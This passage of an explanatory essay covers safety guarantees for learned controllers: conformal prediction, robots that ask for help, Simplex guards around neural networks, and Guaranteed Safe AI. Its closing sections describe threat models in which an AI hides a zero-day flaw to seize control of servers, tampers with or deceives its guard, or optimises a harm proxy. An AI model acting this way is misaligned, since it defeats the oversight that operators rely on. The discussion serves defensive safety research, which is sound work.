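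At the minimum, k equals n and the margin is the largest error in the calibration set, so a single unusual case determines it. This can give the more accurate model the wider range. If the engineer in the example asks for 95 percent coverage instead of 90, k is 19 and the network's margin rises from 1.3 to 11 m, which makes its range 16 to 38 m. The formula's margin rises only from 7.8 to 9.0 m, so its range of 21.8 to 39.8 m is now narrower than the network's, although the network is still far more accurate on a typical stop.

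A more accurate model gets narrower ranges only if its large errors are also smaller, and the fewer misses a designer permits, the larger the errors the ranges must cover. If the designer can accept one miss in ten or a hundred and has plenty of data, there is little reason to give up accuracy to get honest ranges. The case for keeping the accurate model is much weaker when a failure is acceptable only once in a million stops.

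Pasche and colleagues try to extend the method to such failures. Their example is flood forecasting, where regulators may demand more certainty than the available records can support. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how often values beyond the largest observed ones occur. It relies on the fact that for many distributions, the part above a high threshold u has approximately the same mathematical form. If a share p of the calibration errors exceeds u, the margin for a miss rate α is

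q = u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/α)^ξ − 1]

Here σ describes how widely the large errors spread, and ξ describes how slowly their frequency falls off. The statistician estimates both from the errors above u.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 errors exceed 2 m and σ is 0.5 m. For a miss rate of one in a million, the margin is 11.8 m if ξ is 0.1 and 43.1 m if ξ is 0.3. Fifty errors are too few to distinguish reliably between these two values of ξ. Pasche and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for the margin and use its upper end. They set aside part of the permitted miss rate for the chance that this interval is wrong.

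The new ranges are finite, and in simulations and river data they improve on the standard method's. But the guarantee is weaker. It holds only if the confidence interval is reliable, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the coverage as asymptotic, meaning it approaches the target as the calibration set grows. So for the rarest failures, the accurate model also depends on an assumption about events nobody has observed.

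### Limiting the average harm

Split conformal prediction counts misses but doesn't measure their size. The network's 90 percent range in the example would be the same if its worst error had been 1.4 m or 100 m instead of 11 m. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to limit the average size of a loss that the designer chooses.

The designer first needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases, such as the extra distance at which the car starts to brake. The loss might be the number of metres by which the car overshoots its stopping point. It must have an upper limit B, and it must never increase when λ increases. The designer computes the average loss R(λ) on the n calibration cases and chooses the smallest λ for which

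(n/(n + 1)) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is now the permitted average loss. The left side is the average over n + 1 cases if the new case suffers the worst possible loss, B. The real average over these cases can't be higher. Because the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss is at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule is identical to split conformal prediction.

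In one test, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used images of polyps in the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model failed to mark, and the limit was 10 percent. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781 others, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. On average, the model missed 9.87 percent of the pixels, so the method met the limit with almost no unnecessary caution.

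Severe losses again require a lot of data. If the car can overshoot by up to 50 m, then with 19 calibration stops the term B/(n + 1) alone is 2.5 m. To guarantee an average overshoot of at most 1 cm, the designer needs at least 4,999 stops, even if the car overshoots in none of them. An average of 1 cm still allows a 50 m overshoot in one stop out of 5,000. A designer who considers one such crash worse than many small overshoots has to assign it a larger loss, which raises B and the amount of data needed.

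The condition that more caution never increases the loss is easy to violate. A car that brakes earlier is less likely to hit what is in front of it but may be more likely to be hit from behind. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that for such losses the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the designer chooses. They propose replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the system very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a milder one that corrects only the average loss and omits the allowance for the new case.

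*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. First, the condition on the loss makes the choice of λ stable, which roughly means that adding one case to the data hardly affects the result. Second, this stability limits the expected loss. Designers can therefore get a guarantee for other losses if they can show that their procedure is stable.

### Robots that ask for help

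When a model has to choose between actions, a conformal method gives a set of options instead of a range of numbers. If the set has only one option, the system acts on it, and if the set has more, the system asks someone. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo, a system of this kind for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language.

For each instruction, a language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option. To calibrate the system, the researchers labelled the correct option in 400 scenarios, which took them 1.5 to 4 hours. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. They calculate q from these scores as before. In a new scenario, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

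Suppose the threshold 1 − q is 0.2 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both exceed the threshold and enter the set, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the instruction mentions the plastic bowl and the model gives that option 0.9, it is the only option in the set and the robot acts without asking. When the robot asks, the person picks the correct option if it is in the set and stops the robot otherwise. If people always answer correctly, a plan can fail only when the set omits the correct option, so the coverage of the sets is also a guaranteed success rate for the plans.

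In an office kitchen test with a target success rate of 85 percent, KnowNo chose the right plan in 87 percent of trials and asked for help in 67 percent. Without help, the same language model was right in 62 percent of trials. A simpler method, which adds options until the model's own probabilities reach a preset total, needed help in 81 percent of trials to match KnowNo's success rate.

Ren and colleagues also tried a weaker model, GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options on the list. The system still chose the right plan in 87 percent of cases, but it asked for help in 86 percent. This supports the central claim of the second position, since the error bound was just as reliable with the weaker model, though the system had to ask for help more often.

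However, the guarantee covers only the plan. In the kitchen, the robot completed just 76 percent of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also doesn't account for people who give wrong answers.

Tasks with several steps are harder because each action changes the situations the robot meets next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one case and basing its score on the step where the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. In a test in which a robot arm sorted toy food, the target was 75 percent, and the system chose correct plans in 76 percent of trials, compared with 41 percent without help. But it asked at least one question in 92 percent of trials, and a robot that needs someone nearby that often saves less work than one that guesses, though it is safer.

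Later research mostly tries to reduce the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) train the language model to produce smaller sets. If the correct option is already in the set, the training penalises wrong options that also exceed the threshold. The threshold shifts as the model changes, so they recalculate it regularly during training. Afterwards they calibrate the finished model in the usual way, which preserves the guarantee. In their tests, robots with this training asked for help less often than robots with ordinary training.

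*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) improves the score instead. A model lists what the person might have meant, such as the left or the right hole for a block, and gives each intention a probability. It then estimates how well each possible action fits each intention. This makes the model less overconfident when no available action is suitable, and the robot asks less often while coverage remains high.

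### Calibration and single decisions

A robot that asks a question every time would also meet its target, so the guarantee does not show whether the system can tell easy cases from hard ones. Good decisions about single cases depend on this ability. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that researchers often confuse such a guarantee with this ability.

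Its main example is an image classifier that is right half the time and passes its less certain cases to a person. The table compares four ways of estimating the classifier's confidence. The first treats all images alike, and the other three each sort them into two equal halves.

| Stated confidence in each half | Actual accuracy in each half | Calibrated | Accuracy on the images it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
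| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | yes | 50% |
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | yes | 60% |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | yes | 80% |
| 90% and 70% | 80% and 20% | no | 80% |

The first three sets of numbers are perfectly calibrated, but only the third separates right answers from wrong ones well. The fourth separates them equally well despite being badly overconfident. Calibration helps in choosing a cut-off. Someone who wanted 80 percent accuracy and trusted the fourth set would keep every image, because the average confidence is 80 percent, and would be right only half the time. But anyone with enough labelled cases can find the right cut-off without calibrated probabilities.

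This weakens the case for the second position less than it may seem. A more accurate model usually separates cases better too, and a designer can measure this on the same held-out data. Still, a certificate of 90 percent coverage is not enough to show that a system will brake, or ask, at the right moments.

### Assumptions that an engineer can inspect

Someone who prefers the simple model can reply that an engineer can check its few assumptions before the car has to stop, for example by using a thermometer to check for the risk of ice. Exchangeability is a single assumption, but it concerns everything that might affect the network's errors, including the road, the camera, the tyres and the habits of other drivers, so no instrument can measure it in advance.

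Engineers can test exchangeability only after new errors have occurred, by checking whether their ranks are spread evenly among the old ones. If five of the next ten stops fall outside 90 percent ranges based on a large calibration set, conditions have almost certainly changed. This test suits a forecaster whose daily errors do little harm, but it is much less useful if the first large error is a crash.

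Calibrating each group separately also requires knowing which groups matter. For the formula, engineers can work these out from physics, since anything that lengthens the stop has to act through the speed or the deceleration. The network can also fail for reasons unrelated to braking, such as low sun shining into its camera, and engineers can't collect calibration stops for a condition they haven't thought of.

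## Letting a simple controller guard a complex one

Engineers can't list every way a neural network might fail, but they can limit the consequences. In a Simplex architecture, the network stays in control only while a simple, well-understood controller could still take over and keep the system safe. The system can therefore use the more accurate network whenever that condition holds. Nobody has to analyse the network, because the safety proof covers only the simple controller and the rule for switching to it.

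### A sorting program that cannot give a wrong answer

Lui Sha, the computer scientist who pioneered the idea, explains it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify. It also has a verified copy of bubble sort, a slow textbook method that repeatedly swaps neighbours in the wrong order. The fast program works on the list only through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete them. When the fast program finishes, this component goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

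The result is always a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast program does. Sorting a million items takes a fast method about 20 million comparisons and bubble sort up to 500 billion. Checking the order takes one million, which adds about 5 percent to the fast method's work. At worst, the correct answer arrives late. The fast program must not be able to change the items, because otherwise it could return a million zeros and pass the check for order.

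Sha points out that the guarantee would hold even if a human did the sorting. He makes a similar point about pumps that let patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify how a patient in pain will behave, but the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

Sorting is an unusually easy case because checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Steering commands often have no comparable test for correctness. Sha instead checks a weaker condition, that the command will leave the system in a state the simple controller can handle. This check rejects commands that might make the system unstable, though it can allow clumsy or wasteful ones.

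### The Boeing 777 and the price of extra versions

Sha's main practical example is the flight control software of the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is a sophisticated program that Boeing developed for the 777. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years and engineers understood well. According to Sha, the aircraft should fly under the normal controller only in conditions where the secondary one could keep it stable. The example illustrates the design but isn't evidence of how well fallbacks perform in service.

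Sha had argued in 2001 that a simple backup is also a good use of a limited budget. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's article, sets out the argument. It assumes that complex programs contain more faults, that additional effort makes a program more reliable but with diminishing returns, and that every version has to share the same budget. A simple formula with these properties is

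R = e^(−C/E)

where R is the probability that a program completes its task without failing, C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it, all in suitable units.

Suppose C is 1 and the budget is 10. A single team that spends the whole budget produces a program that works 90.5 percent of the time. If three teams each write a version with a third of the budget, each version works only 74.1 percent of the time, and a majority of the three is right 83.3 percent of the time, which is worse than the single program. If half the budget instead goes into the complex program and half into a backup that is a tenth as complex, the complex program works 81.9 percent of the time and the backup 98 percent. With a perfect check that calls in the backup whenever the complex program fails, the whole system works 99.6 percent of the time.

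These figures hold only if the versions fail independently and the check never errs, and Sha concedes that neither condition is easy to achieve. Voting also does better with a larger budget. Under this formula, it becomes more reliable than the single program once that program is about 96 percent reliable, though the simple backup remains more reliable than both. The assumption that the check is perfect matters more than the assumption of independence. If the check misses one failure in ten, the system's failure rate rises from 0.4 to 2.1 percent, so most of the benefit of a simple backup depends on switching to it in time.

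### When the brakes have to take over

Besides the two controllers, a Simplex system has a decision module that chooses at regular intervals which controller acts. The module can't wait until the system breaks a safety limit, because a car that brakes only when it touches a wall has already crashed. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "recoverable region" for the states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The module has to switch to the simple controller before the system leaves this region.

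Take a vehicle that approaches a wall at 10 m/s, with a simple controller that does nothing but brake at 4 m/s². Braking takes 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m, but switching at 12.5 m would be too late. The module decides only every 0.1 s, and between two decisions the complex controller may do anything, including accelerate at the vehicle's maximum of 4 m/s². In the worst case, the following happens before and after the next decision:

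- The vehicle travels 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 1.02 m and reaches 10.4 m/s.
- The brakes then need 10.4²/(2 × 4) = 13.52 m to stop it.

The module therefore has to switch to the brakes if the wall is less than 14.54 m away. Otherwise, the complex controller can run for another 0.1 s, because the brakes can still stop the vehicle in time afterwards. The module then repeats the calculation with the new speed and distance. Each approval leaves the vehicle able to brake in time, so it never hits the wall, whatever the complex controller commands. The formula is the RSS rule from the first section for a stationary front car.

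Infrequent decisions make the rule more cautious. With one decision per second the threshold would be 36.5 m, and with a hundred per second it would be 12.7 m. The module can also allow more commands if it checks the actual command instead of assuming the worst one. A command to coast for 0.1 s, for example, is safe from 13.5 m. Phan and colleagues describe both approaches, along with a third that computes all the states the system could reach in one step.

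The guard is still only as precise as its model. In the earlier braking example, the network would have braked at 28 m, but the crude formula allowed for stops of up to 44.1 m. A guard based on that formula would take over before the network braked, so the network's better estimate of the stopping distance would go unused. The network could still steer smoothly, choose lanes and plan a route. Splitting the work between two controllers therefore preserves performance only if the complex one is useful for something other than judging the safety limit.

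### Systems that cannot simply stop

A stick balanced on its end falls over if its controller stops acting. For systems like this, engineers often find the recoverable region with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to each state. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing while the simple controller is running. If V starts at or below some value c, it never rises above c, just as a marble rolling down the inside of a bowl never climbs above its starting height. If all states with V up to c are safe, they form a recoverable region.

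For example, a cart on a track has to stay within 1 m of a mark. Let x be its distance from the mark in metres and v its velocity in m/s, and let the simple controller accelerate it by −x − v. One suitable function is

V = 1.5x² + xv + v²

Under the simple controller, V changes at a rate of −(x² + v²), which is negative until the cart rests at the mark. The largest c that keeps x within 1 m is 1.25. A cart that is 0.8 m from the mark and moving back at 0.5 m/s has V = 0.81, so the complex controller can stay in charge. If the cart is moving outwards at the same speed, V = 1.61 and the module should already have switched to the simple controller.

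The simple controller would stop the second cart at 0.91 m, which is within the limit. The switch comes too early because the states with V up to 1.25 form an ellipse, while the full set of recoverable states has a different shape. As with the wall, the module also has to check where the system could be at the next decision, as well as where it is now.

The designers have to prove that the simple controller keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in the region, and that the switching rule never lets the system leave the region between two decisions. They don't have to prove anything about the complex controller. Sha also requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, and that the simple part runs on time and works correctly under all the faults the designers allow for.

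Deriving the switching rule by hand is difficult for complicated systems. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) automates this step. It starts from a barrier certificate, a function similar to V that separates the states the controller can keep safe from the unsafe ones. In tests on a detailed model of a microgrid, a small local power network, the rule kept the system safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs. It also switched only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, so little of the neural controller's performance was lost.

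### Handing control back

In the original design, the simple controller stayed in charge after a switch until a person re-enabled the complex one. This is safe, but a rover that stops permanently at the first mistake often won't reach its destination. Phan and colleagues therefore add a rule for switching back, which has to be stricter than the rule for taking over, or control could flip back and forth at the boundary. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, their simulated rover switches to the brakes if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The neural network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

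While the simple controller drives, the network keeps computing the commands it would have given. A training program penalises those that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. In 456 of 10,000 runs, the rover switched to the simple controller. Phan and colleagues then compared the network before and after this retraining, without a guard, from 1,000 starting points. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The guard thus helped make the network much safer, but the network still needed it.

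The second example is a simulated insulin pump, where the simple controller can only turn the insulin off. It can't remove insulin that is already in the body, so it has to take over well before blood sugar gets too low. A deliberately undertrained network led to an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, but in none after retraining.

A guard can also make a network worse if the network isn't trained on its own mistakes. In a test with a balancing pendulum, one training program replaced each unsafe command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. Without the guard, the resulting networks gave unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 runs. Another program kept the unsafe commands in the training data with a large penalty attached, and its networks gave no unrecoverable commands.

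### Checking the fallback while the system runs

For a group of aircraft, even the fallback may be too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore check each fallback plan just before the system might need it:

1. The complex controller proposes the next command.
2. An unverified planner adds a sequence of commands that should keep the system safe afterwards.
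3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the system stays safe throughout and ends in a state that remains safe indefinitely, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

For the vehicle at the wall, a plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 s and then brake to a standstill. The system needs one safe plan at the start, and after that the module always has a checked plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe even if both the complex controller and the planner are faulty. They also prove that the module never overrides the complex controller if all the controller's commands are recoverable, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts that plan.

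In tests of the method, simulated F-16 fighters flew towards the centre of a circle from all sides and had to stay 1,500 feet (about 460 m) apart. The planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that engineers had analysed mostly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet, whereas the checked system kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused much larger detours, with a minimum separation of 5,342 feet compared with 1,600 feet for the checked system. With fifteen, the networks alone caused a collision, while the checked system kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

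A margin of half a foot is of little use unless the simulation predicts the aircraft's positions to within that distance. Mehmood and colleagues say the method needs an accurate model of the system. In a separate test with seven robots, they replaced the simulation with reachability analysis to allow for sensor errors and disturbances, and the check took about 2 milliseconds.

Computing time also limits the aircraft system. A laptop could simulate one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the system had two seconds for each decision. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could check only about seven seconds of flight for each. Checking longer plans would need parallel or faster computers. If a check finishes late, the module falls back on the stored plan, which doesn't endanger the aircraft but takes control away from the complex controller.

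### Guards for deep-learning controllers

A problem with building these guards around real neural networks is that the networks usually run on large software systems, which can be slow, crash or be open to hackers. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the network and the guard on the same chip but separate them with a hypervisor, a small program that controls which parts of the hardware each side can use. Only the guard's side can drive the motors. The guard also switches to the simple controller if the network's output arrives late.

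They tried this on a physical pendulum and a rover. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the guard took over, steadied it and returned control to the network. The rover's guard lowers the speed limit as obstacles get closer. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the guard slowed the rover near the walls and it finished the course without a collision. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

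However, the pendulum's guard departs from the theory by checking only the current state, not the next one, to save computing time. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a stability guarantee requires predicting the next state, but add that leaving this out never caused a failure in their experiments and that their estimate of the recoverable region was very cautious. This is probably good enough for a pendulum, but it replaces a worst-case bound with a record of successful tests. The rover's speed limits also come from trials.

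Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, try to make the guard less cautious without giving up the proof. They study a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path. A state that is recoverable on one bend may not be on another, so the region of states that are recoverable on all bends is small. They therefore compute a separate region in advance for each range of curvatures. As the robot drives, the decision module uses only the states that are recoverable on all the bends just ahead. They also give the robot more than one simple controller, and the module accepts a command if any of them could recover from it. On the physical robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

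In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough to keep this robot safe. For more realistic physics, Jäger and colleagues had to find by experiment how far ahead the module needed to look.

A guard for a self-driving car also has to detect obstacles without relying on the network. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) uses a laser scanner and a geometric method that is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. This detection limit determines the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time.

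In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the driving network ignore an obstacle and ran each set-up ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone hit it every time. With a guard, the car always stopped but never finished the route. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the network alone passed it safely every time, but with a guard that had no lane information, the car finished only once. They then gave the guard the network's own estimate of the lane boundaries, and the car finished seven times. In a separate simulator, the guard also sent the obstacle's position to a planner that could change lanes, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

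Letting a guard use unverified information usually defeats the guard's purpose. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guard, which uses unverified lane estimates, still protects against every failure to detect an obstacle, provided that the lane estimate is correct. They argue that a car with wrong lane estimates would be in danger anyway. But the same network produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections, so low sun might make both wrong at once. Their analysis shows that in this case the guard that uses lane estimates can be less safe than the one that doesn't, although it is never worse than having no guard. The extra completed routes therefore come with a risk that these tests did not measure, because they assumed correct lane estimates.

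### Foundation models in physical systems

Some vehicles and drones now use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image-understanding systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Foundation Model Assurance Stack for such systems. A foundation model helps turn sensor data into a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects, their positions and their relations. Tests show where the system tends to fail, and engineers use formal verification to derive monitors and safety limits. A Simplex layer applies these monitors and limits while the system runs.

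Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The foundation model can contribute to any plan, but the plan takes effect only while the safety conditions hold. If a single action breaks a rule, the guard can block or change it. If the assumptions behind the model's competence no longer hold, a verified controller takes over, for example by braking a car or making a drone hover. A software agent can't brake or hover, so even choosing this controller is difficult.

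Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda without experiments, and they acknowledge its gaps. An alarm threshold that engineers set from test results does not provide a formal guarantee. A worse problem is that the symbolic description may be wrong. If it leaves out a pedestrian, the car can satisfy every rule about pedestrians and still hit that person. Unlike the guard at the wall, which measured the distance itself, a guard that checks a foundation model's description of a street depends partly on the model it is supposed to limit.

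A guard can also check whether a model's plan matches its instructions. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) compares the current navigation command with the path planned by a driving model that takes in images and text. This could catch a plan to turn left after an instruction to turn right. But a path can match the instruction and still lead into another car, so this check can't replace measuring distance.

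### What the guarantee assumes

In the worst case, the vehicle that passes the check at 14.54 m stops exactly at the wall. Small errors in the assumptions are therefore enough to cause a crash:

| What goes wrong | Speed at which the vehicle hits the wall |
|---|---|
| The sensor overstates the distance by 1 m | 2.8 m/s |
| The switch happens 0.1 s late | 4.1 m/s |
| The brakes achieve 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 5.2 m/s |

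Designers can allow for such errors if they know how large the errors might be. A possible sensor error of 1 m raises the threshold to 15.54 m, and the weaker brakes raise it to 19.05 m. These allowances come from measurements, like the ranges behind other worst-case bounds. Many of the published proofs don't account for such errors. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can access the system's full state, and Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles don't move towards the car.

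The system also has to start in a recoverable state and not be pushed out of it by anything outside the model. If a truck pulls out 10 m in front of the vehicle, which needs 12.5 m to stop, no switching rule can prevent the crash.

Finally, the guard has to be protected from the complex controller. The proof covers every command that the complex controller could send, including hostile ones, but only if the controller cannot affect the system in any other way. The proof does not apply if the controller can change the guard's code, delay its calculations or supply it with a false distance.

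## The doubt that a simple model can constrain advanced AI

Sceptics doubt that anyone can build a model that predicts the effects of an advanced AI's actions and is still simple enough to analyse. A guard that stops a vehicle before a wall needs little more than a formula for braking, but a guard that limits an AI agent writing software or managing a power grid needs a model of what the agent's actions will do to computers, machines and people.

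Their main target is Guaranteed Safe AI, the most ambitious plan for using models of this kind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe it as a family of approaches with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes that, according to the world model, the outputs meet the specification, or that the probability of violating it stays below a limit.

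One of their examples is an AI that translates programs between programming languages. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. If the verifier accepts the translation, a company can use it without understanding the network that wrote it.

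Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this much confidence, and they compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers understood the theory better. They also grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, a causal model that human experts have fully audited ranks in the middle, and a proven simplification of the laws of physics ranks near the top. One system can combine several levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of its users.

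### From a set of probabilities to a limit on risk

The model of the users has to be imprecise because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI. They propose a model that lists what people might do without giving each choice a probability, and the verifier has to check every possibility. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and a common way to represent it is with a set of probabilities rather than a single one.

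Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid proposes to switch off one of a town's two supply lines for repairs. The town loses power if the other line fails. Engineers know from past records that this happens with a probability of 1 percent at normal demand and 10 percent at high demand. They don't know how likely high demand is, because it depends on what the residents do. If p is the probability of high demand, the risk of a blackout is

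0.10 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09p

If the engineers know only that p is between 5 and 30 percent, interval arithmetic gives a risk between 1.45 and 3.7 percent. The verifier uses the upper end, so it allows the repair if the limit is 4 percent. If the engineers know nothing about p, the upper end is 10 percent and the verifier forbids the repair. A planner who used a best guess of 10 percent for p would calculate a risk of 1.9 percent, although the true risk might be almost twice as high.

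The model may also be wrong. If its probability of failing is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of being safe in reality over n steps. With ε at 0.1 percent, this gives at least 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. Long guarantees therefore need an extremely reliable model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, recommends approving the AI for short periods and adding a Simplex-style monitor and backup in case observations deviate from the model.

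### The problem of the hidden vulnerability

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees that the onboard software would run as designed but no proof that the craft would land.

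Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to the objection that the guarantee is conditional, but it doesn't show that a model with honest ranges would be precise enough to use.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pressed this second point in a discussion with Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors. His example, which he took from another researcher, concerns zero-days, security flaws that the software's makers don't know about. Suppose an AI writes programs for a company's servers, and one program in a thousand contains a hidden flaw that would let an attacker, or the AI itself, take control. A crude model can't identify the flawed program, so it gives each one a risk of between 0 and 1 percent. If the company's limit is 0.1 percent, the verifier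 rejects all thousand programs. If the limit is raised to 1 percent, it accepts them all, including the flawed one.

More caution doesn't help here, because the range is honest but the same for every program, so no limit can separate the safe ones from the dangerous one. To separate them, the model has to be good enough at analysing code to find a flaw that a highly capable programmer may have hidden on purpose. Greenblatt thinks this probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. The developers would then need a second, readable system about as capable as the first. He thinks this very likely won't work, even with vast amounts of AI labour. He is also sceptical about proofs, since it is hard to prove anything about a model that takes too much compute to run on many inputs.

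Skalse answered that the model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for the outputs that the AI can produce, so it doesn't have to be as good at prediction as the AI. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the whole climate, and cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. Skalse suggested that specifications such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might also need only a modest model. For a system that designs drugs, he proposed a detailed model of the human body, which would have to represent toxicity in detail but could leave out most other subjects the AI covers.

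Greenblatt was not convinced, because the variables in the specification can depend on anything else in the world. He compared the proposal to a text predictor that has to be good only at scientific papers in lower-case letters. The predictor would still need to understand the science, even though its task sounds narrower. He agreed that developers should check outputs wherever they can, for example by requiring an AI to prove that its code doesn't leak secrets through side channels. But he doubted that a new world model would allow many important checks that existing tools can't already do.

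### Where the variables can be separated

The two positions are compatible for some specifications. An earthquake, a lorry and a storm all affect a bridge through forces, so an engineer who has an upper bound on the forces doesn't need to know what causes them. Designers can sometimes restrict an AI's effects in a similar way. If a program can affect a water pump only by setting its speed between 0 and 100 percent, they can use a model of the pump and the pipes to calculate an upper bound on the damage, whatever happens inside the program. But they have to make sure that the program has no other way to affect the world.

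A chatbot's advice has no such bottleneck. Its effects depend on what the reader believes, whom they tell and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a precise rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. A simpler measure, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until an AI starts to optimise for that measure.

Proofs are another way to avoid needing an intelligent guard. A proof can be very hard to find, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. The AI can therefore do the difficult work, as the fast sorting program did in Sha's example, while a simple checker decides whether to accept the result. This weakens the zero-day argument for any flaw that people can define, such as access to memory outside a program's own area. The checker would reject a program without a valid proof, and the AI could then write a simpler program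 that it can prove safe. But a proof rules out only the kinds of flaw that people thought to list.

Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a more general reason for optimism. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the accurate model may exist only inside the AI's own network, in which case the AI would be dangerous and no one would have a model they could inspect.

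### Taking the most cautious of many theories

If people can't write one adequate model, a computer could learn many and act on the most pessimistic of those that fit the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive limits on the probability of harm in this way. If one of the models is correct, the highest risk that any of them predicts can't be lower than the true risk, even if most of them underestimate it.

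Some members are less credible than others. In Bayesian statistics, each theory starts with a prior weight, which rises or falls depending on how well the theory predicts the data. The committee might look like this for one proposed action:

| Theory | Weight after seeing the data | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 4% | 30% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

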